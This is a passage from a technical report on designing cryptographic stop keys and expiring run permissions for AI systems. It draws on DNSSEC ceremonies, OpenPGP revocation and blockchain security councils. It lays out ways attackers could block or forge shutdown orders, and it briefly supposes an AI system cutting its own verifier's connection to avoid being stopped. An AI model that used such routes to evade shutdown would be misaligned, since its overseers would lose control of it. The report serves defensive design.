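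The budget leaves out the time a system takes to stop after the verifier accepts an order. Cutting its network connection may take seconds, while shutting down thousands of machines without damaging other customers' work could take much longer.

### When someone steals a delegated key

If a thief copies the duty desk's key for one data center, the theft does not by itself prevent a genuine stop, because the desk can still use its own copy. But the thief can now forge pauses, and the agency would need days or weeks to assemble the root keyholders to sign a revocation notice.

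A thief might also use the key to block genuine orders. In the fictional example at the start, the verifier compared each order's serial number with earlier ones to stop an attacker from resending an old order. If the verifier accepts only numbers higher than the last, the thief could sign one order numbered 999,999,999, and the verifier would then reject the desk's real order number 8. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. When the root keyholders replace a stolen timestamp or snapshot key, computers using the framework delete the numbers they had stored for the timestamp and snapshot files. A stop verifier should likewise delete its stored numbers when a stolen key is replaced. It should also keep a separate record of serial numbers for each key, so that a thief with the duty desk's key could not block the senior officials' orders.

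Short certificates limit how long the thief can continue. If the agency notices the theft and the custodian stops releasing certificates for that key, the key will become useless within ten days, and after about six and a half on average, because the newest certificate always has between three and ten days left. But if nobody notices, the weekly releases will renew the thief's permission as well as the desk's. The desk should therefore generate new keys every quarter, as Verisign does with the ZSK, so that a stolen key eventually stops working even if nobody notices the theft.

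Certificates that lasted only an hour would limit the damage further, but somebody would have to release new ones 24 times a day. An attacker who disrupted the releases for a few hours would leave the duty desk unable to stop anything. By contrast, if nobody renews an AI system's run permission, the system halts.

Narrow scope limits what the thief can do in the meantime. The stolen key works at one data center and can pause its systems for only one hour a day, so over ten days the thief could cause about ten hours of false pauses. With a key that covered all ten data centers and had no time limit, the thief could in principle halt everything for all ten days, or 2,400 data-center hours.

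The verifier has to enforce the limit as a daily total. If it capped only the length of each pause, the thief could send a new order every hour.

More keys also give thieves more to steal. If each key has an independent 1% annual chance of theft, the chance of losing at least one of ten keys is 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single key that covers every site. The expected number of affected data centers is the same, 0.1 a year. Separate keys mainly prevent a single theft from affecting all the sites at once. They do this only if the agency stores them separately, so ten keys on one officer's token would offer almost no benefit.

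A separate revocation key is the only one of these remedies that works within minutes. Certificate authorities already do something similar when they use a root key to certify another key that signs notices about which certificates are valid. In the agency's version, any two of five revocation officers could sign a cancellation, and the verifiers would check for one every few seconds. If the officers took ten minutes to act after someone noticed the theft, the thief would keep access for about ten minutes rather than six and a half days.

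The power to revoke stop keys is dangerous because someone who wanted to keep an AI system running could steal the revocation keys, cancel every delegated certificate, and leave nobody able to stop the system until the root keyholders met. The revocation officers in this design can therefore cancel only the duty desk's certificates, so that two senior officials could still order a shutdown after such an attack, in about 33 minutes in the bad case. If someone stole the officials' keys, the agency would have to wait for their certificates to expire or for a ceremony. This risk seems acceptable because a thief would need two of their five keys to make use of them.

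The officers could also suspend a certificate for a day while they investigated a suspected theft, and restore it if they found none. The CA/Browser Forum does not allow suspension for website certificates, but it seems useful for stop keys because officers would hesitate to cancel the duty desk's authority permanently on a suspicion.

The designers must also decide what a verifier should do when it cannot get the latest list of cancellations. If it ignores every order until the connection returns, an attacker can prevent a stop by cutting the connection. If it obeys every order, a thief can use a canceled key by cutting the same connection. A reasonable compromise would be for the verifier to obey orders for a one-hour pause, which does limited harm, and orders from the senior officials, whose certificates the officers cannot cancel anyway. The restart panel's orders can wait until the connection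 returns, since a delayed restart is usually less dangerous than a false one.

Verifiers also need to know whether their list is recent. The agency could use an automated key to sign the number of the latest list every minute, like the timestamp key in the framework. Someone who stole that key could hide a cancellation but not forge one.

### Whether the ceremony guards the wrong key

A critic could object that the safes, witnesses and cameras protect the root key, which is never itself used to stop an AI system. A duty officer carries a token holding the key that can halt the system, so a sensible attacker would target the officer rather than the safe.

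A root key ceremony does not protect a delegated key from being stolen afterward, and a forged order could interrupt a hospital's work within a minute of the theft. The agency should therefore spend a good deal on protecting the delegated keys. It could keep them in tokens that never release the private key, require a PIN, and have the verifiers notify the whole duty team of every order they receive, so that a forged order would at least reveal the theft.

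But the ceremony protects the limits on those keys. A thief with the duty desk's token cannot extend its certificate, add another data center or remove the one-hour limit, because those changes require the root key. If the root key were stolen, the thief could certify a new key with no limits, and the revocation officers could not cancel it.

The root key also makes it easier to recover from the theft of another key. Without a root key, engineers would have to visit the data center to replace the stolen key in the verifier. Until they finished, the staff there would have to choose between obeying an attacker's orders and switching off the verifier. Switching it off would end the false pauses but leave the AI system without a working stop, which may have been the attacker's aim. With a root key, the agency can certify a spare key for each data center at the quarterly ceremony, store the spares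 in a safe, and start using one the same day it is needed.

The strength of this reply depends on how much each certificate permits and for how long. If the agency gave its duty desk a single key that covered every system and every action for five years, a thief who stole the token holding that key would gain almost as much as from stealing the root key, and the critic would be right.

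## Signing in advance: sealed stop orders and permissions that expire

If an agency gives its duty desk a delegated key, a thief could use the key to sign new orders. The root keyholders could avoid this by signing everything the desk might need at a quarterly ceremony, so that the desk would hold finished signatures and no key. The DNSSEC root already works this way, since one ceremony supplies Verisign with signatures for a whole quarter. For AI systems, the keyholders could sign stop orders and lock them away. They could also sign run permissions, which a system needs to keep running and which expire unless someone renews them.

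### A quarter's signatures from one ceremony

IANA's 2022 procedure divides each quarter into nine slots of ten days and extends the last slot if the quarter has more than 90 days. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) keeps the nine slots during a change of signature method that will take about three years.

The KSK signs one list of keys for each slot. Each signature lasts 21 days, so it remains valid for 11 days after the next one takes effect. In the example from CircleID, the first signature ran from 1 to 22 October 2022 and the second started on 11 October. If Verisign's systems had failed to switch lists that day, its staff would have had until the 22nd to fix the problem. The margin is slightly shorter at the end of a long quarter. The ninth slot that autumn lasted 12 days, so its signature expired on 10 January, nine days after the new quarter began.

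Under IANA's 2025 policy, a signature made with the KSK must normally expire within 180 days. Regular ceremonies stay well within this limit. On the standard timetable, the last signatures made on 11 February 2026 expired on 11 July, 150 days later. The limit matters because nobody can take a signature back. If the keyholders signed five years of key lists at once, they would give up most of their control over the root zone for that period.

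IANA can sign further ahead if it expects a long disruption. It added this exception in April 2020, shortly before the ceremony that produced nine months of signatures. Under IANA's disaster recovery procedure, staff estimate how long the disruption will last, tell the Crypto Officers, and draw up a plan for executives at ICANN and its affiliate to approve. Verisign's executives must also consent. Verisign then prepares extra requests, and IANA signs them at the next ceremony.

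IANA must hold each extra set until every signature in it is within 180 days of expiring. Under that rule, IANA would have had to hold the last set from April 2020 until mid-October. It keeps copies at a secure facility and off site, storing physical copies in tamper-evident bags and encrypting digital ones.

A thief who broke into this store would gain very little, because a signed key list can't be used to forge internet names without the matching private ZSK, and verifiers reject the list before its start date. Stealing a signed stop order is much more serious because it works without any other key.

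### Stop orders in sealed envelopes

Users of OpenPGP, a standard for signing and encrypting email, have long prepared for emergencies by signing in advance. When they create a key, they can also make a revocation certificate, a signed statement that nobody should use the key any longer. Someone who later loses the key can't sign anything with it but can still publish the certificate. The OpenPGP program Sequoia PGP makes a revocation certificate with each new key and stores the certificate on the user's computer.

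GnuPG, another OpenPGP program, adds a note to the file. In an example on the website Code Maven, the note calls the certificate "a kind of 'kill switch'" and warns that nobody can retract it after publication. To prevent accidental use, GnuPG also inserts a colon that the user must delete before the certificate will work, but this would not slow a thief down.

The draft standard *OpenPGP Certificate Grammar* (Gallagher and Gillmor, 2026) describes giving the revocation certificate to a trusted person, who can then revoke the key at any time. It recommends agreeing beforehand on a signal for when to act, and advises against stating a reason in the certificate, because nobody can know the reason in advance.

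A sealed stop order would let one person use the authority of a whole quorum. Skipping the second official's approval would save 3 to 12 minutes in the earlier time budget, minus the time to open a safe. The order would still work if the HSM had failed or several keyholders had lost their tokens.

The drawback is that whoever holds the order can use it, so the keyholders would be giving one person a power that they had deliberately divided among several. However, that person could do only what the order authorizes. A thief with one sealed order could stop one site once, whereas a thief with the duty desk's key could sign a new pause every day until the certificate expired.

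A signature made weeks in advance also cannot show that the Secretary has made the determination the American draft bill requires, so a company might reasonably ask for separate proof.

#### What the order contains

The order needs to name a data center, an action, a maximum duration, a start date, an end date and a serial number. Naming the data center also means the order would cover a system that moved there after the ceremony.

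The fictional agency with ten data centers would need 30 orders, one for each of three actions (a one-hour pause, a one-day pause and a shutdown) at each site. To stop three sites, the holder would send three orders. Preparing an order for every possible combination of sites would take 1,023 orders for each action.

The verifier should record the serial number of every order it carries out, and it can delete each number after that order's end date. If it instead accepted only numbers higher than the last, sending order 30 would make orders 1 to 29 unusable. The agency would also need spare orders for each site, since a holder might need to stop the same site more than once.

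An order to resume should never be in the envelope. A thief who found both could undo a genuine stop.

#### How long it lasts

An OpenPGP revocation never expires. That is reasonable for someone who can make a new key, but a forgotten stop order with no end date would remain dangerous indefinitely. On DNSSEC's timetable, the holders would receive new orders every ten days, each valid for 21 days. They would always have at least 11 days left on their current set, and a lost order would be dangerous for at most 21 days.

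Thirty orders for each of nine slots comes to 270 orders a quarter. Signing them would be easy, but delivering new envelopes to people in several cities every ten days would be tiresome and would tempt people to take shortcuts. The agency could make the orders last a whole quarter if its verifiers also checked a list of canceled serial numbers. It could then cancel a missing order within minutes, but an order that someone had secretly copied would remain dangerous for much longer. In most cases, the shorter period seems safer for shutdowns and the longer one acceptable for brief pauses.

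#### Counting and destroying the copies

A tamper-evident bag protects a document less well than it protects an HSM, because a thief needs only a photograph of the document. The count of copies therefore has to start while the order is still on the signing computer. Staff could run that computer without a disk drive, print the orders in front of witnesses, and switch the computer off before anyone left the room.

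Each holder's copy should be a separate order with its own serial number, so that if someone misused one, the verifier's log would show whose copy had leaked. The ceremony script would record the serial number, the bag number and the holder. At the next ceremony, witnesses would check the returned bags against that list before staff shredded the contents on camera. If a bag was torn or missing, the agency would cancel the order, just as IANA discards a new key if it loses track of a backup in transit. Shredding reduces the number of copies that someone could misuse, but a photograph of an order would still work until the order expired or was cancelled.

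The agency could also split an order between people. *Revocation in OpenPGP* (Gillmor and Gallagher, 2025) leaves open how to split a revocation certificate so that some of its holders can reassemble it. The agency could use secret sharing. It would encrypt the order, give the encrypted file to the data center in advance, and divide the decryption key among three people so that any two could rebuild it. Those two could use an ordinary computer, because the key would reveal only an order that they were about to publish anyway. They could even read their shares over the phone, since a 128-bit share is 16 words long with the word list from the DNSSEC ceremonies. Releasing the order would again require a quorum, but a small one that needs no HSM.

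Gillmor and Gallagher also propose a separate key that can only revoke the owner's key. The owner can never withdraw this power, so a thief who has taken over the owner's key can't stop the trusted person from revoking it. Permanent authority would be a mistake for a stop key, because anyone who stole the separate key could use it forever.

None of these precautions helps if the order never arrives. Gallagher and Gillmor warn that an adversary can delete a revocation from an OpenPGP certificate, and the certificate will then look valid. An AI system's defenders face the same problem if an intruder, or the system itself, can cut the verifier's connection.

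### Permissions that lapse

The verifier lets the system run only while the system has a current run permission, so the signers can stop it by declining to sign another one. Cutting the connection also stops the system, instead of protecting it from a stop order.

The delay depends on how long a permission lasts, *L*, and the time between renewals, *R*. If the signers decide to stop the system just after issuing a permission, it can keep running for the whole of *L*. If they decide just before the next renewal is due, it has only *L* − *R* left. The system therefore stops between *L* − *R* and *L* after the decision. If the decision is equally likely to come at any time, the average delay is *L* − *R*/2.

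With ten-day slots and 21-day signatures, a refusal to sign would take effect after 11 to 21 days, or 16 on average, if the signers handed over one permission at a time. IANA sends Verisign a whole quarter's signatures at once, so a refusal would take much longer. If the KSK's holders had decided on 13 August 2026, the day after ceremony 62, to sign nothing more, and Verisign had already received the new signatures, the last of those signatures would have expired on 10 January 2027, 150 days later.

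| Permission lasts | Renewed every | Delay after the decision to stop | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 10 days | 11 to 21 days | 0.1 |
| 4 days | 1 day | 3 to 4 days | 1 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | 48 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0 to 5 minutes | 288 |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 4 to 5 minutes | 1,440 |

Guaranteeing a stop within five minutes requires permissions that last no more than five minutes. The signers must then renew the permission at least 288 times a day to keep the system running, and one late message would still halt it. Signing ceremonies are too slow for this. The fastest DNSSEC ceremony took 84 minutes to reach the signing program, and at that pace a day's 288 ceremonies would take 403 hours.

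The keyholders could instead sign all 25,920 permissions for a 90-day quarter in one session and have a computer release one every five minutes. But anyone who copied the computer's files could keep the AI system running for the rest of the quarter. If a delegated key signed each permission when it was due, anyone who stole that key could also keep the system running.

In both cases, stopping the system within minutes means telling a computer to stop issuing permissions, and that computer still has to verify that the order is genuine. The problem is easier, though, because the order goes to one computer in the agency's own building rather than to ten data centers, and an attacker cannot keep the AI system running by cutting a cable.

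Run permissions also reverse the effect of a quorum. If three of seven keyholders must sign a stop order, any three can stop the system, but if three of seven must sign a run permission, any three can keep it running, and stopping it takes five refusals. A five-of-seven rule for permissions would let any three stop it by refusing to sign. A stolen permission key lets the thief keep a dangerous system running, whereas a stolen stop key lets the thief halt a safe one.

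### Licenses built into chips

The chip that runs the AI system could also verify the run permission. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licenses" for data center chips, mainly to enforce export controls. A security module on each chip would block it from operating without an up-to-date license. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, so one of them would control the signing key. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop strong enough security in 18 months to four years. In September 2026, Axios still described the idea as a proposal.

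*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that would be much harder to disable, with thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie chose licenses over stop orders because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

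To renew its license, a block generates a random number and sends it to the signers, usually through the chip's owner. The signers return a signature on that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working. Because the random number is new each time, an old license cannot be used again.

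The random number also rules out signing in advance, since the signers cannot know it before the block generates it. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks per chip and two licenses per block per day. That is two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second, so a key ceremony could create the keys, but an automated system would have to use them constantly to sign the licenses.

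Because the block counts operations, it does not need a clock, which an intruder could set back. But counting operations makes the delay harder to predict. A chip running at half speed takes twice as long to use up its allowance, and an idle chip's allowance remains available for later. If the signers send several licenses early, the allowances add up, much as Verisign's stock of signatures does.

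Petrie suggests that the signers could be domestic regulators or countries that have signed an international agreement, but leaves open how they should decide whether to renew. To prevent theft of the keys, Petrie recommends a quorum of independent parties, HSMs, and different keys for different batches of chips. Building the public key into the circuits makes it harder to misconfigure, but the choice of signers then has to be right before the factory makes the chip.

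*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, calls Petrie's design the most detailed of its kind but rates hardware off-switches as largely theoretical. Companies would need years to build the chips and longer to replace the existing ones. The review rates control by cloud providers as possible now, since they can suspend a customer's account or refuse to run an unlicensed model. A provider could probably check run permissions in software long before chips could. Those checks would not cover companies that own their chips or customers who move to a less regulated country.

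### If nobody is left to sign

The most serious objection to run permissions is that losing the signers would halt every system that depends on them. With a stop key, the same loss would leave the systems running. An attack could cause the halt, but so could a fire, a strike, a lapse in funding or a bug in the renewal software.

An attacker could also cause a shutdown deliberately. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question how to protect an off-switch from human hackers or from a misaligned AI that shuts off other AI systems. With run permissions, such an attacker could destroy the signers' keys, or just disconnect them until the permissions expire, without having to forge anything.

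Petrie suggests guarding against lost keys by keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, with HSMs and strict physical controls. For broken connections, Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as emergency routes. Using different keys for different batches of chips would also keep one lost key from disabling all the chips.

These measures work well against the loss of a key or a cable, but long licenses delay the stop. If the signers disappear just before a renewal is due, the system runs for another *L* − *R*. That is also the shortest possible delay after a decision to stop. So if a designer gives the signers two days to recover from a disaster, a dangerous AI system will also run for at least two days after the decision to stop it. Two days is realistic because it matches IANA's emergency target.

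Long licenses would not help after a power cut either. In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip is switched off, so every chip would need a new license before it could restart. A storm that cut both the power and the connection to the signers could keep a data center down long after its electricity returned.

A reserve of permissions, like IANA's extra signatures, would help in some designs. The keyholders could sign seven one-day permissions for the coming week and leave them with an independent custodian, who would release them only if the signers were unreachable. But the custodian could also keep the system running for a week against the signers' wishes, so the reserve should be small. Petrie's blocks could not use such a reserve, because they accept only signatures on numbers they have just generated.

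A lapse could also trigger one of the milder steps in the American draft bill, such as slowing the system, instead of a complete halt. A hospital might manage for a day with a slower or weaker system. But slowing a system would not be enough if the signers had refused to renew its permission because it was breaking into other computers, so the verifier would have to move to a full stop after a fixed time.

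The strongest reply is to use run permissions only as a backup for stop orders. If each permission lasted four days and the signers renewed it daily, they would have at least three days to recover from a disaster, one day more than IANA's target. In an emergency, the duty staff would send a stop order and expect it to work within minutes. If an attacker blocked the order, the system would still halt within four days, provided nobody had stolen the permission key.

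## Assembling a quorum within minutes

A sealed stop order covers only the emergencies that the keyholders foresaw, and a run permission may take days to lapse. If an unforeseen emergency cannot wait that long, several keyholders have to agree on a new order and sign it within minutes. They have no time to travel to a safe room, so each must be able to sign from home, an office or a hotel.

### Signing at a distance

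Participants in a root ceremony can see one another, the equipment and the request they are about to sign. Remote keyholders instead need a channel that delivers the request, a way to talk to one another, and a display that shows exactly what they are signing. Each holder carries a hardware token protected by a PIN, and a rota sets who must answer an alert and how quickly.

The best evidence on assembling a quorum quickly comes from blockchains, which are shared ledgers of transactions that many independent computers keep in agreement. Several have a security council, a group of keyholders whose signatures can freeze the network or change its software in an emergency. These keys are fairly similar to a stop key because the network's computers check the signatures and carry out the action immediately. The ledger also publicly records when each action took effect.

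One of these councils belongs to Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members*, the twelve members should live in different time zones, keep a hardware device solely for this role, and be willing to get up at 3 a.m. for a drill. They must also be able to review code and judge for themselves whether a proposed action is a good idea. Each receives $5,000 a month in Arbitrum's own currency.

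The tools can fail even when the people are ready. The ZKsync Security Council (2025), which does the same job for a similar network, reported frequent problems connecting to the website that collects members' signatures. The site worked every time the council needed it for an upgrade, but the council still recommended adding a way to sign without it. The council also had to replace its paging service, which the maker was discontinuing. An intruder who wanted to keep an AI system from being stopped might well attack the signing website before approaching any keyholder, so a stop key would need a second signing route that shares no equipment with the first.

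### Several signatures or one combined signature

With separate signatures, each holder has their own private key. The verifier has all the public keys and accepts an order once it carries enough valid signatures. With a threshold signature, there is only one public key, and the holders have shares of its private key. Each signer makes a partial signature, and a computer combines these into one ordinary signature.

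The toy RSA key from the start of this report shows how that is possible. Its public key was 33 and 3, its private key was 7, and the signature on the digest 4 was 16. Suppose one holder has 3 and another has 4, which add up to the private key. The first raises 4 to the power 3, which gives 64, and divides by 33 to get a remainder of 31. The second raises 4 to the power 4, which gives 256 and a remainder of 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 gives 775, and the remainder after dividing by 33 is 16. This is the signature the whole key would have produced, although nobody put the key together. The toy version needs both holders, but practical schemes use shares like Shamir's, so any *m* of *n* holders are enough.

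The verifier receives the same kind of signature whichever holders took part, so that signature cannot be used to identify who approved the order. Separate signatures identify every approver, which would be useful after a false stop, when investigators would want to know whose keys had signed the order and the agency would want to replace those keys first.

The choice between separate signatures and a single threshold signature has little effect on verification time, since checking three signatures instead of one adds a few thousandths of a second at most. It can have more effect on how long signing takes. Holders can make separate signatures in any order, without their devices communicating with each other. Some threshold methods require the devices to exchange several messages, so one holder's poor hotel connection can delay everyone, although the devices can do part of this work in advance.

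Separate signatures seem the better choice for stop orders, although threshold signatures have an advantage when someone steals a share. The holders can issue themselves new shares of the same key, which makes the stolen one useless if the thief has too few to sign. An ordinary stolen key remains dangerous until the verifiers stop accepting it. But in the two-level design described earlier, the agency could drop the stolen key at the next quarterly ceremony, and until then the thief would still need another official's key.

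*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) combines features of both for companies that look after digital assets. Future quantum computers could break the signature methods in common use, and some of the approved replacements are very hard to turn into threshold signatures. In this design, each member approves an operation with an ordinary signature of any kind and also contributes to a one-time code called a seal. The signatures show who approved, and members can produce the seal only if enough of them take part.

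The seal is *k*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *k*<sub>2</sub>, where *x* is a number calculated from the order and the members hold shares of the two secrets, *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>. For example, if the secrets are 3 and 5, *x* is 6, and every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 11, then 3 × 6 + 5 = 23 gives a seal of 1. Member 1, with shares 5 and 9, calculates 5 × 6 + 9 = 39, which leaves 6. Member 2, with shares 7 and 2, calculates 7 × 6 + 2 = 44, which leaves 0. The straight line with height 6 at position 1 and height 0 at position 2 reaches height 12 at position 0, and 12 leaves 1, which is the seal. The members also reveal their shares so that the verifier can compare them with hashes it stored during setup. This exposes the secrets, so each pair can be used only once.

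A thief who stole enough signing keys still could not approve anything without the shares, provided the members stored the shares separately from the keys. This protection fails for any pair of secrets if those members have already revealed their shares of it for an order that never went through.

The single-use secrets are a problem for a stop key. The members prepare them in batches, and if a batch runs out, nobody can approve anything until the members prepare more. Porechna treats this as an availability problem rather than a safety problem. That is right for a vault, where the money stays where it is, but if a stop key runs out of secrets, a dangerous system keeps running. The design might work better for orders to resume, since delaying those usually does less harm. So far it exists as demonstration software, with tests of two-of-three and three-of-five quorums.

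### How long real councils have taken

A major change to Arbitrum normally needs a public vote and takes at least 42 days, according to *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*. In a security emergency, nine of the twelve council members can make the same change immediately, but they must publish a report afterwards.

The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) gives a timeline for 13 October 2025. Someone had triggered a bug on a test network, and the same bug could have made computers on the main networks disagree about the ledger. The foundation alerted the council on the messaging app Signal at 12:23 p.m. New York time. By 12:45 it had arranged a call, and 11 of the 12 members were available. Engineers sent them the fix, a change to a single setting, at 1:48, and the signed change took effect at 2:30.

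The response took 127 minutes: 22 to assemble the members, 63 to prepare the fix, and 42 to check it, sign it and put it into effect. If the engineers had written the fix in advance, as an agency could with its stop orders, the other steps would still have taken 64 minutes, more than twice OpenAI's half-hour limit. The timing was also convenient, since it was lunchtime in New York and early evening in western Europe.

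The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes a much slower response in May 2026. The alert went out at 00:24 British time on 22 May, after someone discovered a flaw that could have blocked the network's voting system. The order was ready to sign at 18:10 on 24 May and took effect at 18:50, more than 66 hours after the alert. The council could wait because any attempt to exploit the flaw would have spent seven days in a queue where members could cancel it. But the last step took 40 minutes, almost the same as in October. Two cases are too few to establish a typical time, but they suggest that collecting nine signatures takes more than half an hour even when the order is ready.

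On 18 April 2026, a thief took tokens worth about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a financial service that runs on Ethereum and other networks. A group of keyholders had the power to pause the service, and they did so 46 minutes after the theft, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). Five minutes after the pause, the thief tried to take about $100 million more, then tried again two minutes later, but the pause blocked both attempts.

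Some of the stolen money was on Arbitrum, where the council froze about $71 million. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. New York time on 21 April. That must be a day late, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on 21 April. The council therefore acted about 58 hours after the theft.

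Deliberation probably accounts for much of that time. Council member Griff Green spoke of "countless hours of debates" in DL News' *Arbitrum takes back $71m from Kelp DAO hacker*. The decision was contentious because blockchains are supposed to prevent anyone from seizing another person's money. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* argues that a council should publish objective conditions for acting before it needs them. Publishing conditions for an AI stop would also save time, because the signers would only have to decide whether the facts met a condition they had already accepted.

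To freeze the money, the council briefly changed the network's software so that the council could issue a command as if it were the thief. Robby Greenfield, replying on the foundation's forum, pointed out that the same power would work against any account. A delegated stop key avoids this problem if its certificate lists the permitted actions, because even a full quorum could use the key only for those actions.

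These cases provide little evidence about responding to an attack in progress. The ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) lists five urgent upgrades between January and August, all of which fixed flaws that nobody was known to be exploiting.

### Fewer people to stop than to resume

A pause usually needs less thought than a repair. Scroll, an Ethereum network, carried out an emergency pause on the day it received a report of a flaw and installed the fix three days later (Scroll, 2025). In guidance from the security company OpenZeppelin, Lewellen describes a "pause guardian", a person or small group who can halt particular functions without waiting for the full council.

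ZKsync sets different quorums for stopping and resuming. ZK Nation, its governance site, published rules for the original 12-member council that let any three members freeze the network for 12 hours. Freezing it for seven days, or lifting either kind of freeze early, required nine members.

These numbers reflect how much harm each mistake could do. An unnecessary 12-hour freeze delays people's transactions, while a missed one could cost them their money, and resuming too soon could let the attacker back in. A small quorum is also much easier to assemble. If each member has an even chance of being reachable, at least three of 12 will answer 98% of the time, but at least nine will answer only 7% of the time.

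The same reasoning supports the earlier design, in which one duty officer can order a short pause but a restart takes three of seven people. However, ZKsync's experience shows that the two quorums have to be compatible. In April 2026, token holders approved a proposal from the ZKsync Security Council (2026) to cut its membership from 12 to eight. A short freeze still takes three members, but lifting it now takes six.

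Under the old rule, if three members froze the network for a bad reason, the other nine could lift the freeze. Now there are only five others, one fewer than the six needed to lift it, so any three members can impose a freeze and keep it in place until it expires. A 12-hour freeze could do a hospital considerable harm. In general, if *p* of *n* members can pause a system and *r* must agree to resume it, the rest can overrule a pause only if *n* − *p* is at least *r*. A separate restart panel avoids this problem because the people who ordered the pause have no vote on ending it.

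Limits on repeated pauses can also backfire. ZKsync's council must wait three days before using another short freeze and two weeks before another long one, according to OpenZeppelin's (2024) audit of ZKsync's software. ZK Nation adds that once the council has used both, it must carry out an emergency upgrade before it can freeze again. These limits keep a few members from freezing the network repeatedly. But an attacker who tricked three members into a short freeze would know that the council could not order another for three days.

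The duty desk in the earlier design has the same weakness, because a thief with its key could use up the one hour of pausing the desk is allowed each day and then attack. The senior officials could still order a stop, so the verifier should alert them as soon as the desk's hour begins.

Another difficulty is that a pause can run out before the senior officials respond. On ZKsync, anyone can then unfreeze the network. That is a sensible default for a financial system, since a council could otherwise lock up people's savings indefinitely. Under the same rule, anyone who could keep the senior officials from responding for an hour could get a dangerous AI system running again. When the pause ended, the system could instead run under a milder restriction, such as having no network access, until the restart panel decided. A hospital could then use whatever parts of the system worked offline.

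*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) takes unequal thresholds to their limit by requiring no signatures for a stop. Monitoring software halts an AI agent built on a language model when the agent's behavior drifts too far from a baseline. If the drift persists, the system cannot restart itself. A registered person must sign a record that combines the system's evidence with a decision to resume, refuse, or change the baseline. For important decisions, the operator can require signatures from several people.

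Fernandez tested this with three registered signers and seven scenarios, running each scenario 1,000 times. The verifier accepted records with one, two or three valid signatures when the threshold was the same number. It rejected records that were one signature short, had a forged second signature, or counted the same signer twice. All 7,000 results matched the predictions. This is a useful check on the code, but running the same predictable test 1,000 times adds little evidence beyond the first few runs.

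A more informative test sent the verifier the same signed decision 1,000 times. The verifier accepted it every time when it checked only the signature and age, but only once when it also kept a list of the records it had already accepted. The list of serial numbers proposed earlier for stop orders serves the same purpose.

The experiments used software keys, and a program chose the decisions, so they did not measure how quickly or how well people would respond. In the single-signer tests, the verifier rejected any record more than 300 seconds old. The earlier time budget allowed two officials nine minutes to decide and sign even in the good case, so they would often miss the five-minute limit and have to start again with fresh evidence. Fernandez's design also does not cover stolen keys or malicious signers. The signed record would identify whose key had approved a reckless restart but would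 not prevent it.

### Paying people to be reachable

In the ZKsync council's first year, four firms promised to respond to an alert within 15 minutes and four more within an hour, while four individuals had nine hours. A firm can promise a faster response because its employees can take turns being on call, but several of them must then have access to the same key, which gives an attacker more people to bribe or deceive.

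The table shows the longest each quorum would take to respond to the alert if every member meets the promised response time. Members would then need more time to check and sign.

| Period | Members and promised response times | Three members for a short freeze | Enough members for a long freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | 4 in 15 minutes, 4 in 1 hour, 4 in 9 hours | 15 minutes | 9 hours (nine members) |
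| August 2025 to April 2026 | 8 in 1 hour, 4 in 9 hours | 1 hour | 9 hours (nine members) |
| From May 2026 | 8 in 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours (six members) |

The fast responders made little difference to the long freeze, because only eight members had to respond within an hour and the ninth could take eight hours more. Whoever sets the rota for a stop key should therefore look at how long the slowest person needed for a quorum takes to respond, since an average response time would not show that delay.

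As the council has become cheaper, its guaranteed response time for the short freeze has become much longer. Its budget for the year from August 2025 was $1.108 million, including $886,400 (80%) for members' pay. Since May 2026, its eight members have each been paid $3,000 a month, for a total of $288,000 a year. The council attributed the cut to a slower pace of development and the state of ZKsync's treasury.

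A reader of the council's 2025 report had already objected that the budget was excessive for so few emergencies. In 14 months the council had carried out two emergency upgrades to fix real faults and a third as a planned test. Like a fire station, the service should not be judged only by how many emergencies it handles. But the objection is easy to make after a quiet year, and the holders of a stop key would hope for many such years.

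Scroll went further on 1 June 2026, replacing its independent nine-of-twelve council with a three-of-four group from its own team, according to L2BEAT, a site that assesses such networks. Scroll says in its *Governance Update* that it will look for a new kind of council better suited to "current market conditions". An AI company that paid its stop-key holders out of its own budget could do the same in a bad year, which strengthens the case for an independent body with its funding fixed in advance.

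The agency would probably have to pay signers to sit at a desk if it wanted a quorum within a minute or two. Keeping three signers on duty at all times takes 504 hours of work a week, or about 13 full-time jobs at 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. The agency could spend much less by keeping one duty officer at a desk to order short pauses and having the senior officials on call at home.

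A stop key's holders would also have to check that their rota worked. The ZKsync council planned exercises with missing signers, late alerts and a broken website, and suggested a harmless test signing every quarter. A stop key's holders should run such tests more often and without warning, because an announced drill shows only how people respond when they expect one.

### Checking the order in two minutes

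Keyholders who sign quickly may approve something they did not intend. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Its authorized signers approved what looked on their screens like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, but the thieves had altered the web software that displayed the transaction. What the signers actually approved gave the thieves control of the account, without the thieves having to steal anyone's signing key.

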